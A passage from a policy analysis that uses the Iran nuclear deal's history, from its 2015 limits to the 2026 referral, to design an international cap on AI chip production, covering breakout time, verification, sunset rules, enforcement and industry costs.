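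Epoch AI's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023) found that the speed of AI chips at the same numerical precision had doubled about every 2.3 years, or grown 35 percent a year. This rate somewhat overstates the gain per wafer, because chips also got larger. The B200 improved on the H100 by only 14 percent per die in two years, which is a rough guide to progress under a freeze on new process nodes.

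For the example fab, which starts 10,000 wafers a month, the two rates give these results:

| Years after the cap begins | Computing power per wafer, node frozen | Computing power per wafer, no freeze | Wafer starts that keep total computing power constant, node frozen | Wafer starts that keep total computing power constant, no freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 times | 4.5 times | 7,200 | 2,200 |
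| 10 | 1.9 times | 20 times | 5,200 | 490 |
| 15 | 2.7 times | 92 times | 3,700 | 110 |

At first, the fab needs 5.6 months to make the equivalent of 2 million H100s. If its wafer starts stay at 10,000, after ten years it needs 2.9 months if its process node is frozen and eight days if it isn't. Better algorithms and lower-precision arithmetic would shorten both times further.

Iran's plan contained a partial solution. In years 11 to 13, the number of centrifuges was to be adjusted every eight months if their measured performance had changed. Inspectors could similarly measure the computing power per wafer of each approved chip and adjust the fab's allowance. If a new design provided 30 percent more computing power per wafer, the limit would fall from 10,000 wafer starts to about 7,700. Unlike Iran's plan, the rule should set no minimum allowance. Chipmakers would still have some reason to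 improve their designs, since they could sell the same computing power while paying for fewer wafers.

Lowering the allowance would preserve the breakout time only if the fab also had less equipment. But the fab needs at least one EUV scanner, and a single NXE:3800E can support just over 10,000 wafer starts a month. No practical reduction in machines could offset a 20-fold gain, so a cap meant to last ten years would also need a freeze on new nodes.

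### When several limits end together

Iran's plan spread its expansion over three years at a "roughly linear rate". A chip agreement without such a plan could release stored machines and finished research for use on the same day.

Suppose the example fab has three scanners under seal, and its owner spent the years of the cap developing a process and a chip design that together double the computing power per wafer. When the limits end, the scanners raise the fab's capacity from 10,000 wafer starts to 40,000, and with the new technology its computing output rises eightfold. Once production is running smoothly, the time needed to make the equivalent of 5 million H100s falls from 13.9 months to 1.7 months. Installing and adjusting the new process would take a while, but the company could do much of that work in advance on its pilot line.

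Ending the limits at different times would prevent most of this jump. The fab could get back one scanner a year while the freeze on new nodes continued. The limit on chip inventories should last longer than the limit on production, as Iran's stockpile limit was meant to outlast its centrifuge cap. Monitoring of scanner optics and light sources should last longest.

### Choosing how a cap ends

A fixed end date is the easiest rule to apply, and it gives a reluctant government a promise that the restrictions will end. But nobody knows how long the danger from AI will last. A ten-year cap that began in 2027 would end in 2037 even if researchers still could not control the most capable systems.

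Review conferences let governments decide later, with more information. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required its members to decide by majority vote, 25 years later, how long it should continue. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The JCPOA's consensus rule would work badly for a chip cap. If the cap lapsed without agreement, a country that wanted more chips could end it by refusing to extend it. If the cap continued without agreement, the country with the largest existing stock could keep its advantage by refusing to lift it. A majority vote would avoid both problems, but the United States and China would probably refuse to let other countries outvote them.

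Governments could instead make the end of the cap depend on a safety finding. The JCPOA included such a finding, the IAEA's Broader Conclusion, but it could only bring sanctions relief forward. If the agency never reached that conclusion, relief was still due after eight years. A chip agreement could keep the cap until inspectors had accounted for all AI chips and scientists had judged that expansion was safe. Inspectors could account for the chips with methods like the IAEA's, but scientists have no agreed test for whether expansion is safe, and chipmakers and rival governments would press them for a convenient answer.

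Raising a cap gradually requires less confidence at each step than lifting it all at once. Business Standard's *US-Iran draft proposes uranium transfer, reopening Hormuz within 7 days* describes an unconfirmed draft from October 2026 that would require independent verification before each phase. A similar rule for chips might let a fab's permitted computing power rise by 15 percent a year, which would quadruple it in ten years, but only if inspectors had accounted for the previous year's output. If they had not, governments would only have to withhold the next increase, which is easier than reimposing a lifted cap.

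The increase should apply to computing power, because 15 percent more wafers could mean 55 percent more computing power if each wafer also provided 35 percent more. At that rate of improvement, permitted wafer starts would have to fall by 15 percent a year to keep growth in computing power to 15 percent. Gradual release with regular reviews seems the best of these options, provided that the existing limit stays in force when the parties disagree.

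### Investors and a known end date

A new advanced fab typically takes about three years to build and equip, so if a cap were due to end in January 2037, companies would start building around the start of 2034. By late 2036 a country could have several finished fabs ready to open. Its breakout time would have fallen sharply while the limit on wafer starts was still in force.

The JCPOA allowed a similar build-up by letting Iran expand its centrifuge factories after year 8. A chip agreement should therefore count fabs under construction and scanners on order, and release permits for them on the same schedule as permits for production.

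An uncertain end date would reduce early building, because lenders would not want to finance a fab that might stand idle for years. It would also slow recovery, because ASML and its suppliers could lose skilled staff during a long cap and might need years to replace them. Companies with permission to make AI chips might lobby to extend the cap, since scarcity would keep their prices high. Yearly increases in the cap would give suppliers some steady business and chipmakers less reason to build early, because a chipmaker that could add only 15 percent in the first year would gain little from preparing a fourfold expansion.

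## How the limits came apart, 2018 to 2026

Iran kept to the JCPOA's main caps for three and a half years. The IAEA reported every quarter on the number of centrifuges, the enrichment level and the stockpile, and did not find Iran over any of those limits until July 2019, nearly 14 months after the United States left the deal.

### The American withdrawal

President Donald Trump announced the US withdrawal on 8 May 2018. He objected to the end dates on the deal's limits and to its failure to address Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported. He also cited files that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse. The files described Iranian work on a bomb, most of it from before 2004. They were good evidence that Iran had lied about that work, but not that it was exceeding the deal's limits.

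The United States restored its sanctions in August and November 2018. Secondary sanctions did the most damage by threatening to cut foreign companies off from the American financial system if they traded with Iran. The EU forbade European companies to comply, but many left Iran anyway because their American business was worth far more. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to well under a million in little more than a year. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

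The deal gave Iran no way to penalise the United States. Iran could complain to the Joint Commission and, if that failed, stop meeting its own commitments "in whole or in part". For a year it complained and kept to the caps, hoping that Europe would make up for the lost trade.

### Iran's breaches in order

On 8 May 2019 Iran announced that it would stop observing the stockpile limits, and gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking. Days earlier, the United States had threatened sanctions on anyone who took Iran's surplus enriched uranium in exchange for natural uranium. The threat removed the more attractive way of complying with the enriched uranium limit, though Iran could still have complied by diluting the surplus or slowing its centrifuges.

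| Date | What Iran did | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Held 205 kg of enriched uranium (the limit of 300 kg of UF6 contains 203 kg) | 11.6 months |
| 8 July 2019 | Enriched to about 4.5 percent (limit 3.67) | Almost unchanged |
| November 2019 | Enriched at Fordow and with advanced centrifuges; held 372 kg | 7 months |
| February 2020 | Held 1,021 kg, having renounced the limit on centrifuge numbers on 5 January | Just under 3 months |
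| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20 percent at Fordow | 3 to 4 months |
| February 2023 | Held 88 kg at 60 percent, a level it first reached in April 2021 | 12 days |
| May 2025 | Held 409 kg at 60 percent | Under a week |

The estimates up to February 2020 describe an ideal plant and use the same formula as the one-year target, with FDD's figure of 6,200 SWU a year for Iran's capacity from November 2019. The later estimates come from American officials: Antony Blinken shortly before he became secretary of state, Colin Kahl of the Pentagon, and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

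Iran's stock of enriched uranium nearly tripled in the year after February 2020, but the breakout estimate hardly moved. By then Iran already had more reactor-grade uranium than one bomb required, so adding to it only shortened the time to a second and third. Enriching to higher levels was what cut the time to the first:

| Starting material | Uranium needed for one bomb | Work needed | Time for the permitted 5,060 IR-1s |
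|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,070 kg | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67 percent | 840 kg | 1,460 SWU | Under 4 months |
| 20 percent | 147 kg | 290 SWU | 23 days |
| 60 percent | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 5 days |

(The tails for the four rows are 0.3, 0.711, 3.67 and 20 percent.) Even with only the centrifuges the deal allowed, Iran could have made a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium within days if it had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent. The centrifuge cap protected the one-year target only while the limits on enrichment level and stockpile size also held.

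The breaches of 2019 were small and Iran announced them in advance, which suggests it wanted to pressure Europe with steps it could reverse. Larger breaches often followed attacks. Iran renounced the limit on centrifuge numbers two days after the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. After the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh that November, parliament passed a law requiring 20 percent enrichment. An explosion damaged Natanz on 11 April 2021, and within a week Iran was enriching to 60 percent. Iran may have wanted to take some of these steps anyway, but the attacks gave supporters of expansion an argument at home.

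### Lost monitoring

The same law ordered the government to end the deal's extra inspections if sanctions remained in place, and Iran ended them on 23 February 2021. Under a temporary arrangement, the IAEA's cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over only if it got sanctions relief. Inspectors could still visit Natanz and Fordow under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement and measure the uranium there, but they could no longer watch the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

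Inspectors have "continuity of knowledge" when counts, seals and recordings track the inventory without a gap from their first count to the present. If there is a gap, they can count whatever the government shows them, but they cannot tell what it made and removed in the meantime. Suppose inspectors last counted 1,000 rotors, and the factory could make 150 a month. After 20 months without cameras, Iran shows them 3,000. The total could be as high as 4,000, so as many as 1,000 rotors might be in a secret plant.

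Repairing such a gap can take months, as it did at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. An attack in June 2021 damaged the IAEA's cameras there. Iran agreed on 12 September to let the agency service its equipment, but then kept inspectors out of Karaj. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said this prevented the agency from fully restoring monitoring across Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post. He had also told the agency's board that the agency's confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined", according to Crisis Group. Iran did not agree to new cameras at Karaj until December.

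In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment. The agency later reported that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made. The negotiators had meant rotor monitoring to last 20 years, well beyond the caps, but the monitoring worked as agreed for only about five.

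### The strikes of June 2025

The United States and Iran held five rounds of talks in the spring of 2025 and had scheduled a sixth for 15 June. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing that day, and the inspectors never saw the plant, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June.

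The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants and left inspectors unable to account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent. At 49 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for nine, and enriching all of it to weapon grade would take only about 560 SWU. One cascade of 164 IR-6s, working at half the output Iranian officials claimed, could enrich enough for the first bomb in four weeks and for all nine in a little over eight months. Iran would still need working equipment and a way to reach the material. CNA reports that Grossi believed a significant amount of it was in the tunnels at Isfahan.

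Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes, then allowed some visits. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the sites the strikes had not hit. Iran's ambassador to the agency blamed the American and Israeli attacks for the remaining gaps (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). The attacks explain why inspectors lost track of the uranium, which they had been measuring up to June 2025, but not why centrifuge records are missing, because Iran had already restricted monitoring for more than four years before the attacks.

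### Snapback

Under paragraph 36 of the JCPOA, a party could take a serious dispute to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days, and a three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion alongside the ministers' review or in place of it. After five more days in the Commission, if the complaining party still considered the breach significant, it could stop meeting its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.

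Under paragraph 37 of the deal, a notification to the UN Security Council started a 30-day snapback period. The lifted sanctions returned at the end of it unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not block the return of the old sanctions as they could block new ones.

Britain, France and Germany began the paragraph 36 procedure in January 2020 but kept extending the talks. That August the United States tried to use snapback itself, arguing that the Security Council resolution still named it as a participant. The attempt failed because 13 of the Council's 15 members held that the United States had lost this right, its strongest legal tool against Iran, when it left the deal.

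The three European governments notified the Council on 28 August 2025, before their power to do so expired in October. They offered to delay snapback if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran agreed on an inspection plan with the IAEA in September, but the Europeans thought it fell short. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed. The sanctions returned on 27 September. On 18 October, the date originally set for Termination Day, Iran declared that all the deal's restrictions on its nuclear programme had ended. Russia and China supported its position that the resolution endorsing the deal had expired, and rejected the returned sanctions as invalid.

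Snapback restored UN sanctions as its drafters intended, but it did not bring Iran back to the limits. Threatening snapback had probably been more useful than triggering it, because the Europeans could trigger it only once, which also made them reluctant to do so. UN sanctions returned more than six years after Iran first breached the stockpile limit, and by then Israel and the United States had already bombed the enrichment plants.

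### War and the June memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The day before, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, had told American media that Iran was offering to dilute its uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the anti-war news site that published DeCamp's *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended* (2026). Even if the offer was sincere, inspectors would have had to find the uranium before it could be diluted.

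A ceasefire in April led to a 14-point memorandum in June. American officials read it aloud to reporters, and *Iran live updates* (Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey, 2026) reproduces the wording. The two governments gave themselves 60 days, which they could extend, to negotiate a final agreement. Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The memorandum left enrichment to the final agreement and set no limit on centrifuges. The United States would allow Iranian oil exports at once, end its naval blockade within 30 days, and lift other sanctions on a schedule still to be agreed. An American official said that the release of frozen Iranian funds would depend on "verifiable milestones" (Turan, 2026, *US, Iran signed deal to end war, reopen Strait of Hormuz*).

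Until the final agreement, Iran was to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program". Nobody outside Iran could have verified this, because inspectors did not know what the status quo was. Under the 2015 deal, by contrast, sanctions relief came only after the IAEA had confirmed how much uranium and how many centrifuges Iran had.

Ravid (2026), in *Vance leads behind-the-scenes push for new Iran deal*, reports that a further round of talks in Switzerland ended with Iran promising to invite inspectors to its nuclear sites. Shortly afterwards, Iran's Revolutionary Guards resumed attacks on ships, and the memorandum collapsed. The nuclear terms did not cause the collapse, but the agreement combined uranium, shipping, sanctions and a ceasefire, so it could fail over any one of them.

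### Referral and the Isfahan plant

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against it. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the board had deferred this step three times since its June 2025 finding on uranium traces at undeclared sites. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes a June 2026 finding over Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites or report on its nuclear material.

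The referral is unlikely to have much effect. New sanctions need nine votes in the Security Council and no veto, and Russia and China have already rejected the case. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the vote "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Snapback had let the Europeans restore sanctions without facing a veto, but they could not use it again.

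The IAEA's report of 13 November singles out the Isfahan enrichment plant. CNA reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is, what condition it is in or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in the same tunnel network as some of the missing uranium. A working cascade beside a store of uranium enriched to 60 percent would give Iran about the shortest possible route to a bomb, though an empty hall would not add to the danger. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material.

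The same report records one recent inspection, at the Bushehr power station from 12 to 15 September. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes it as the only visit since June 2025, which conflicts with the agency's account of visits in late 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that Grossi said in October he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. His statement fits the view that the strikes stopped enrichment at the known plants, but it gives governments little information about places nobody has inspected.

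Iran refuses to let inspectors back into the damaged sites until the war ends permanently. Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance* reports a complaint by Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, that Iran's enemies attack inspected facilities, disrupt verification and "then use that very disruption as a pretext" for a resolution. Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, says in The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) that Iran built underground sites because of the threat of attack. Their argument has some merit, but it does not justify keeping the uranium's location secret from the IAEA.

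By November, Vice President JD Vance was leading indirect talks through Qatar and Pakistan. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, repeated that no enriched uranium would leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war* reports that Trump said on 1 December, "we're not looking for an agreement in any way, shape, or form". India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran* quotes an Iranian spokesman ruling out nuclear talks until the war and blockade end. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, still thought a deal was possible, with limited enrichment in exchange for open shipping, according to BOL News' *UN chief says US attack on Iran was a miscalculation*.

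### Did the limits fail, or the bargain?

The order of events supports the view that the limits failed for political reasons. Iran kept to the caps while it was receiving sanctions relief, and for more than a year after the United States announced its withdrawal. When Iran exceeded them, inspectors confirmed the first breaches within days. The estimated breakout time fell from a year to three months over about seven months, and every step was public. The limits gave governments the warning they were meant to provide, but the United States was no longer a party to the deal and the Europeans could offer nothing to replace American trade.

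Critics can reply that a good agreement should survive a hostile government's withdrawal, or at least leave the country it limits unable to rebuild its program quickly. Iran had kept its engineers, its test results and about 13,000 stored centrifuges. It could end the special inspections by passing a law. It had never fully explained the uranium traces at undeclared sites, so some governments doubted that the inspectors had found everything. Even without the American withdrawal, the limits would have begun to loosen in 2024.

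The political explanation better accounts for the deal's collapse, since no cap on centrifuges could have kept the United States in. But the critics' explanation better accounts for why the collapse was so dangerous. If Iran had destroyed or exported its better machines, it would have needed longer to take advantage of the American departure, and diplomats would have had more time to negotiate a replacement. No one can know whether Iran would have accepted such terms in 2015, or would have kept to the limits until 2031 if the United States had stayed.

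### A sponsor that leaves

A chip agreement would be similarly vulnerable to an American withdrawal. ASML develops and makes its EUV light sources partly in San Diego, so the United States could leave the agreement and still use export controls to deny parts to fabs that were complying with it. Those fabs would be in the same position as European companies in 2018, when the deal still allowed them to trade with Iran but US sanctions made doing so too costly.

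When diplomats tried to revive the JCPOA in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which the Biden administration could not give. A treaty approved by the US Senate would be somewhat harder to abandon than the JCPOA, which the Senate never ratified, but American presidents have withdrawn from ratified arms treaties too. Protecting compliant fabs from the effects of a withdrawal would probably be worth more than a stronger promise. For example, fabs could keep a year's supply of critical spare parts in a neutral country and receive them automatically if a supplier's government left the agreement. The parts would keep existing scanners running without letting a fab exceed its cap.

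### Penalties that hit one side only

Snapback could restore sanctions on Iran but could not penalize the United States for leaving. Iran could respond only by exceeding the limits, which made everyone less safe. The equivalent in a chip agreement would be a right to match another party's excess. If an American fab went from 10,000 to 12,000 wafer starts a month, a Chinese fab could do the same, adding a total of 4,000 wafers a month, enough for 144,000 more AI processors. That right might deter a breach, but it would double the excess if deterrence failed.

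Deposits would be better, because losing one does not add to anyone's output. Each party could place money, spare light sources or finished AI chips in a third country and lose part of the deposit for each violation. The penalties should start small. The Europeans waited six years to use snapback partly because it was all or nothing, whereas a government might impose a modest fine within a month. A deposit still would not stop a country that valued leaving more than its deposit.

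### Capacity that returns faster than inspectors

After the September 2021 arrangement, Iran and the IAEA took three months to agree on new cameras at Karaj. In three months, the example fab makes 1.08 million AI processors at its permitted rate of 10,000 wafer starts a month. If inspectors lost access for 18 months, about as long as the IAEA has now been without knowledge of Iran's uranium stocks, the fab could make 6.5 million. Records from memory and photoresist suppliers would help inspectors estimate the total afterwards, but even an estimate accurate to within 5 percent could miss about 320,000 processors, enough for three clusters of 100,000 each.

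Under the MIRI draft, a fab that inspectors cannot track has to stop making AI chips. Iran's experience suggests that a government expelling inspectors would ignore that rule, so the stop should not depend on its cooperation. Suppliers could halt deliveries of photoresist and scanner parts as soon as monitoring ended, without waiting for a vote. If the fab held only the three months' supply of photoresist assumed earlier, it could still finish 1.8 million processors before it had to stop, which is an argument for keeping less photoresist there. The suppliers' governments would also have to be willing to enforce the halt against an ally.

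### Bombing the capped sites

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes in their discussion of enforcement, and a government that feared an AI breakout might well consider attacking fabs. The Iranian case is mixed evidence for doing so. Bombing seems to have stopped enrichment at the known plants, which sanctions had not done. But it also cut inspectors off from nine bombs' worth of uranium and gave Iran a reason to keep them away.

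The second effect could be worse for chips. An air strike on a fab would stop its production for a long time, but it would not destroy the chips that had already shipped, and one truck can carry several thousand of them. A government expecting an attack would want to disperse its chips and stop reporting where they were. It might not even declare its data centres accurately in the first place if an attacker could use the list to choose targets.

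An agreement could reduce that fear by forbidding attacks on any site while inspectors have access to it. It should also require inspectors to return within days of any attack and recount the chips before anyone negotiates over blame. Neither rule would restrain a government that thought it faced an imminent threat, but they would give a country under attack a reason to keep its inspectors, because it would lose the ban's protection if it expelled them.

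## One sanctioned state and many commercial chip makers: where the comparison fails

Under the JCPOA, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear industry, and other governments lifted sanctions in return. Governments that capped chip production would have to accept the limits themselves, and most chip factories belong to profitable companies with customers around the world.

### Who would cap whom

By 2015 the UN Security Council had sanctioned Iran and ordered it to stop enriching uranium. It has issued no comparable order on chip production to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan, the Netherlands or China, where the leading fabs and their suppliers are. The United States and China could each veto such an order.

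Drawing on the Iranian case, Wasil (2024) warns in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the IAEA can inspect and report but cannot punish, so enforcement depends on what the most powerful governments want. He also cites Syria. In 2021 the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban suspended Syria's privileges for violating it, but Russia protected Syria from stricter measures in the Security Council. Under a chip agreement, the most powerful governments would have to enforce the limits against themselves.

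Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests access to chips as the reward for joining. A country could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its rules on AI. Most countries buy their AI chips, so they would have a real incentive to join. It would do little for Taiwan or South Korea, which would need another reason, such as money or a security guarantee.

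The United States could also try to cap production at other countries' fabs without their consent. Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points* describes the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The Commerce Department can extend the rule to new equipment or named companies without a vote in Congress. Washington could therefore threaten to cut off tools to TSMC or Samsung unless they reduced output. Steinfeld argues that American controls already hurt American companies and push China to build its own industry. A cap imposed only on allied fabs would probably make both problems worse.

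The deal's inspections, seals and numerical limits could work for any country, but its penalties and voting rules could work only for a country that is outnumbered, as Iran was.

### Equal or frozen shares

Iran was the only country the deal limited, so the negotiators did not have to divide a total among producers. Suppose chip negotiators allow 10 million AI processors a year, which takes about 23,000 wafer starts a month at 36 working processors per wafer. Suppose also that TSMC makes 90 percent of them, all in Taiwan. Two simple rules then give these results:

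| Rule | Taiwan's yearly limit | Average limit for South Korea, the US, Japan and China | Time to make 2 million processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at present shares | 9 million | 250,000 | Taiwan 2.7 months, the others 8 years |
| Equal shares | 2 million | 2 million | 12 months each |

(The times ignore spare equipment and existing chips.)

Equal shares would give every producer a one-year breakout time. But TSMC would have to cut its output of AI processors by 78 percent, while Japan and China could expand their advanced capacity far beyond its current level.

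Freezing each country's share of production would avoid that upheaval, but the treaty would then preserve the current leaders' advantage. Japan accepted a similar arrangement in 1922, when it agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have, and in 1934 it gave notice that it was leaving. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was more successful. It froze rich countries' production of ozone-destroying chemicals at about the 1986 level, then required cuts, and gave poorer countries ten more years. However, manufacturers soon had substitutes to sell, and AI chips have no comparable substitute.

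The United States might also object to frozen national shares. TSMC is investing $265 billion in Arizona, according to *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (The Business Times, 2026). If shares were based on where chips are made now, some of its fabs there could be left without permission to make AI chips. Assigning shares to companies instead of countries would let TSMC move production to Arizona, but it would also shorten the American breakout time.

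Dividing the chips might be easier than dividing the factories. Most AI chips already leave the country that makes them, so the agreement could share out finished chips more evenly while leaving production much as it is. China would gain, because Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre processors there in its latest forecast (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026). The United States would have to reverse years of policy, so it would probably insist that the chips stay in monitored data centres. Negotiators could still use the breakout calculation, but would have to do it separately for each country.

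### What a flat cap would cost

In 2015 the US Treasury secretary, Jack Lew, estimated that sanctions relief would give Iran free use of about $50 billion of its frozen money. SK hynix earned more than that in a single quarter, with an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won (about $62 billion) from July to September (SK hynix, 2026). Samsung's chip division had sales of 147.1 trillion won (about $110 billion) that quarter, according to RTTNews' *Samsung Q3 Operating Income Surges* (2026).

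A cap would start costing companies money almost immediately. The next table compares three companies' latest quarterly sales with the midpoints of their forecast ranges for the next quarter. The figures come from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), ASML (2026), NVIDIA, Mint and Market Business News.

| Company | Latest quarter | Forecast for the next | Sales lost if output and prices stay the same |
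|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | $53.3 billion | $6.6 billion |
| ASML | €11.7 billion | €14.7 billion | €3.0 billion |
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $130 billion | $14.2 billion |

Adding these losses together would count some money twice, because Nvidia pays TSMC to make its chips.

A longer cap would cost far more. TSMC (2026) had sales of $40.2 billion in the second quarter, 12 percent more than in the first. With the third-quarter result and the fourth-quarter forecast, that makes about $176 billion for 2026. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips but is broader, brought in 68 percent of revenue in the third quarter, which suggests about $120 billion for the year. If a cap held those sales at the 2026 level, TSMC would lose:

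| Yearly growth without a cap | Sales lost, 2027–2029 |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | $77 billion |
| 25 percent | $212 billion |
| 44 percent (TSMC's forecast for all its sales in 2026) | $420 billion |

The size of a cap would also depend on which period's sales it was based on. TSMC's fourth-quarter forecast is equivalent to $213 billion a year, so a cap based on that quarter would allow $37 billion more in yearly sales than one based on the whole of 2026. Companies would therefore have a reason to raise output while governments negotiated.

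Chipmakers have also committed heavily to expansion. TSMC plans $60 billion to $64 billion of capital spending this year. Samsung plans 76.8 trillion won (about $58 billion) for chips, according to Báo Mới's *Samsung chi 29 nghìn tỷ won đầu tư quý III* (2026). A flat cap would leave some new plants idle.

Existing contracts would be another problem. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that SK hynix told investors its memory was "effectively sold out" through 2029. Nvidia has committed to $390 billion of future supplies and capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Under the JCPOA, any returning UN sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed. A similar exemption would badly weaken a chip cap, because long-term agreements already cover more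 than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Governments would need to release companies from deliveries due after a short transition, perhaps a year.

### Higher prices and compensation

Chipmakers could recover much of the money they would lose under a cap by charging more for scarce chips. TSMC keeps about 66 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs. If its AI-related sales would otherwise have grown by 25 percent a year from 2026, it could earn the same gross profit in 2027 on unchanged output by charging 17 percent more. By 2029 it would need to charge 63 percent more than in 2026.

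Memory makers have recently managed increases of this kind. SK hynix's prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers and phones, rose by a percentage in the high 20s in one quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). Its operating profit was 632 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026).

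But those prices rose because AI companies wanted more memory than anyone could supply. The MIRI draft would allow a production cap but also ban large training runs, so AI companies might not pay as much for chips. The market analyst Zavier Wong, quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), expects that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending. It is hard to predict whether a cap on supply would raise prices more than a limit on use would lower them.

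ASML would benefit least from scarcity, because it sells the machines that fabs need to expand. Machines made up 72 percent of its €11.7 billion in quarterly sales, and service and upgrades made up the other €3.3 billion. A cap would not end all machine sales, since fabs would still replace old scanners and buy new ones for other chips. Demand for the machines is also set to exceed supply, so a modest cap might shorten the wait for them before it reduced ASML's sales.

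Replacing TSMC's lost gross profit in the 25 percent case would cost about $140 billion over three years. The CHIPS Act of 2022, America's main subsidy law for the chip industry, provided $52.7 billion, according to Steinfeld. Governments could raise the money by selling production permits. At $5,000 per chip, about 16 percent of the 2025 price of an H100, permits for 10 million chips would bring in $50 billion a year. Buyers would pay for the cap, and governments could use some of the money to compensate equipment makers. That seems fairer than leaving the whole gain from scarcity to companies already making record profits. Iran received sanctions relief only after inspectors had confirmed its first reductions, and it would make sense for these payments to follow the same order.

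### Competition and trade law

Competition law bars chipmakers from agreeing among themselves to produce less, and in the United States executives can go to prison for it. Samsung and Hynix, now SK hynix, pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory prices and paid US fines of $300 million and $185 million.

A government order would better protect chip makers from antitrust claims, but it would have to require the limit, not just encourage it. Chinese vitamin C makers spent 16 years in American courts after buyers accused them of fixing prices and volumes. A court ordered two companies to pay about $147 million in 2013, and an appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 because Chinese law had required them to coordinate. Each country in a chip agreement would therefore need a law that set the quota and exempted compliance from its competition rules.

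Letting companies trade allowances would create another risk. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, so one of them could buy allowances and leave them unused to push up prices. The agency running the system could prevent this by taking back unused allowances and offering them to the other two.

World trade rules generally forbid limits on exports other than taxes and duties. Under a 1986 agreement with the United States, Japan discouraged its chipmakers from selling abroad at very low prices. The European Community complained, and in 1988 a trade panel found that Japan's measures illegally restricted exports. China lost a case in 2014 over its export quotas on rare-earth metals. A production limit would be easier to defend if it treated domestic and foreign buyers alike. Governments would have more trouble defending a plan to divide the finished chips among countries, and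 would probably have to rely on the national security exception.

That exception also covers obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace. The Security Council endorsed the JCPOA in a resolution, and a binding resolution on chips would strengthen the legal case for a cap. The endorsement would be worth copying even if the Council never had to enforce anything.

### Civilian demand

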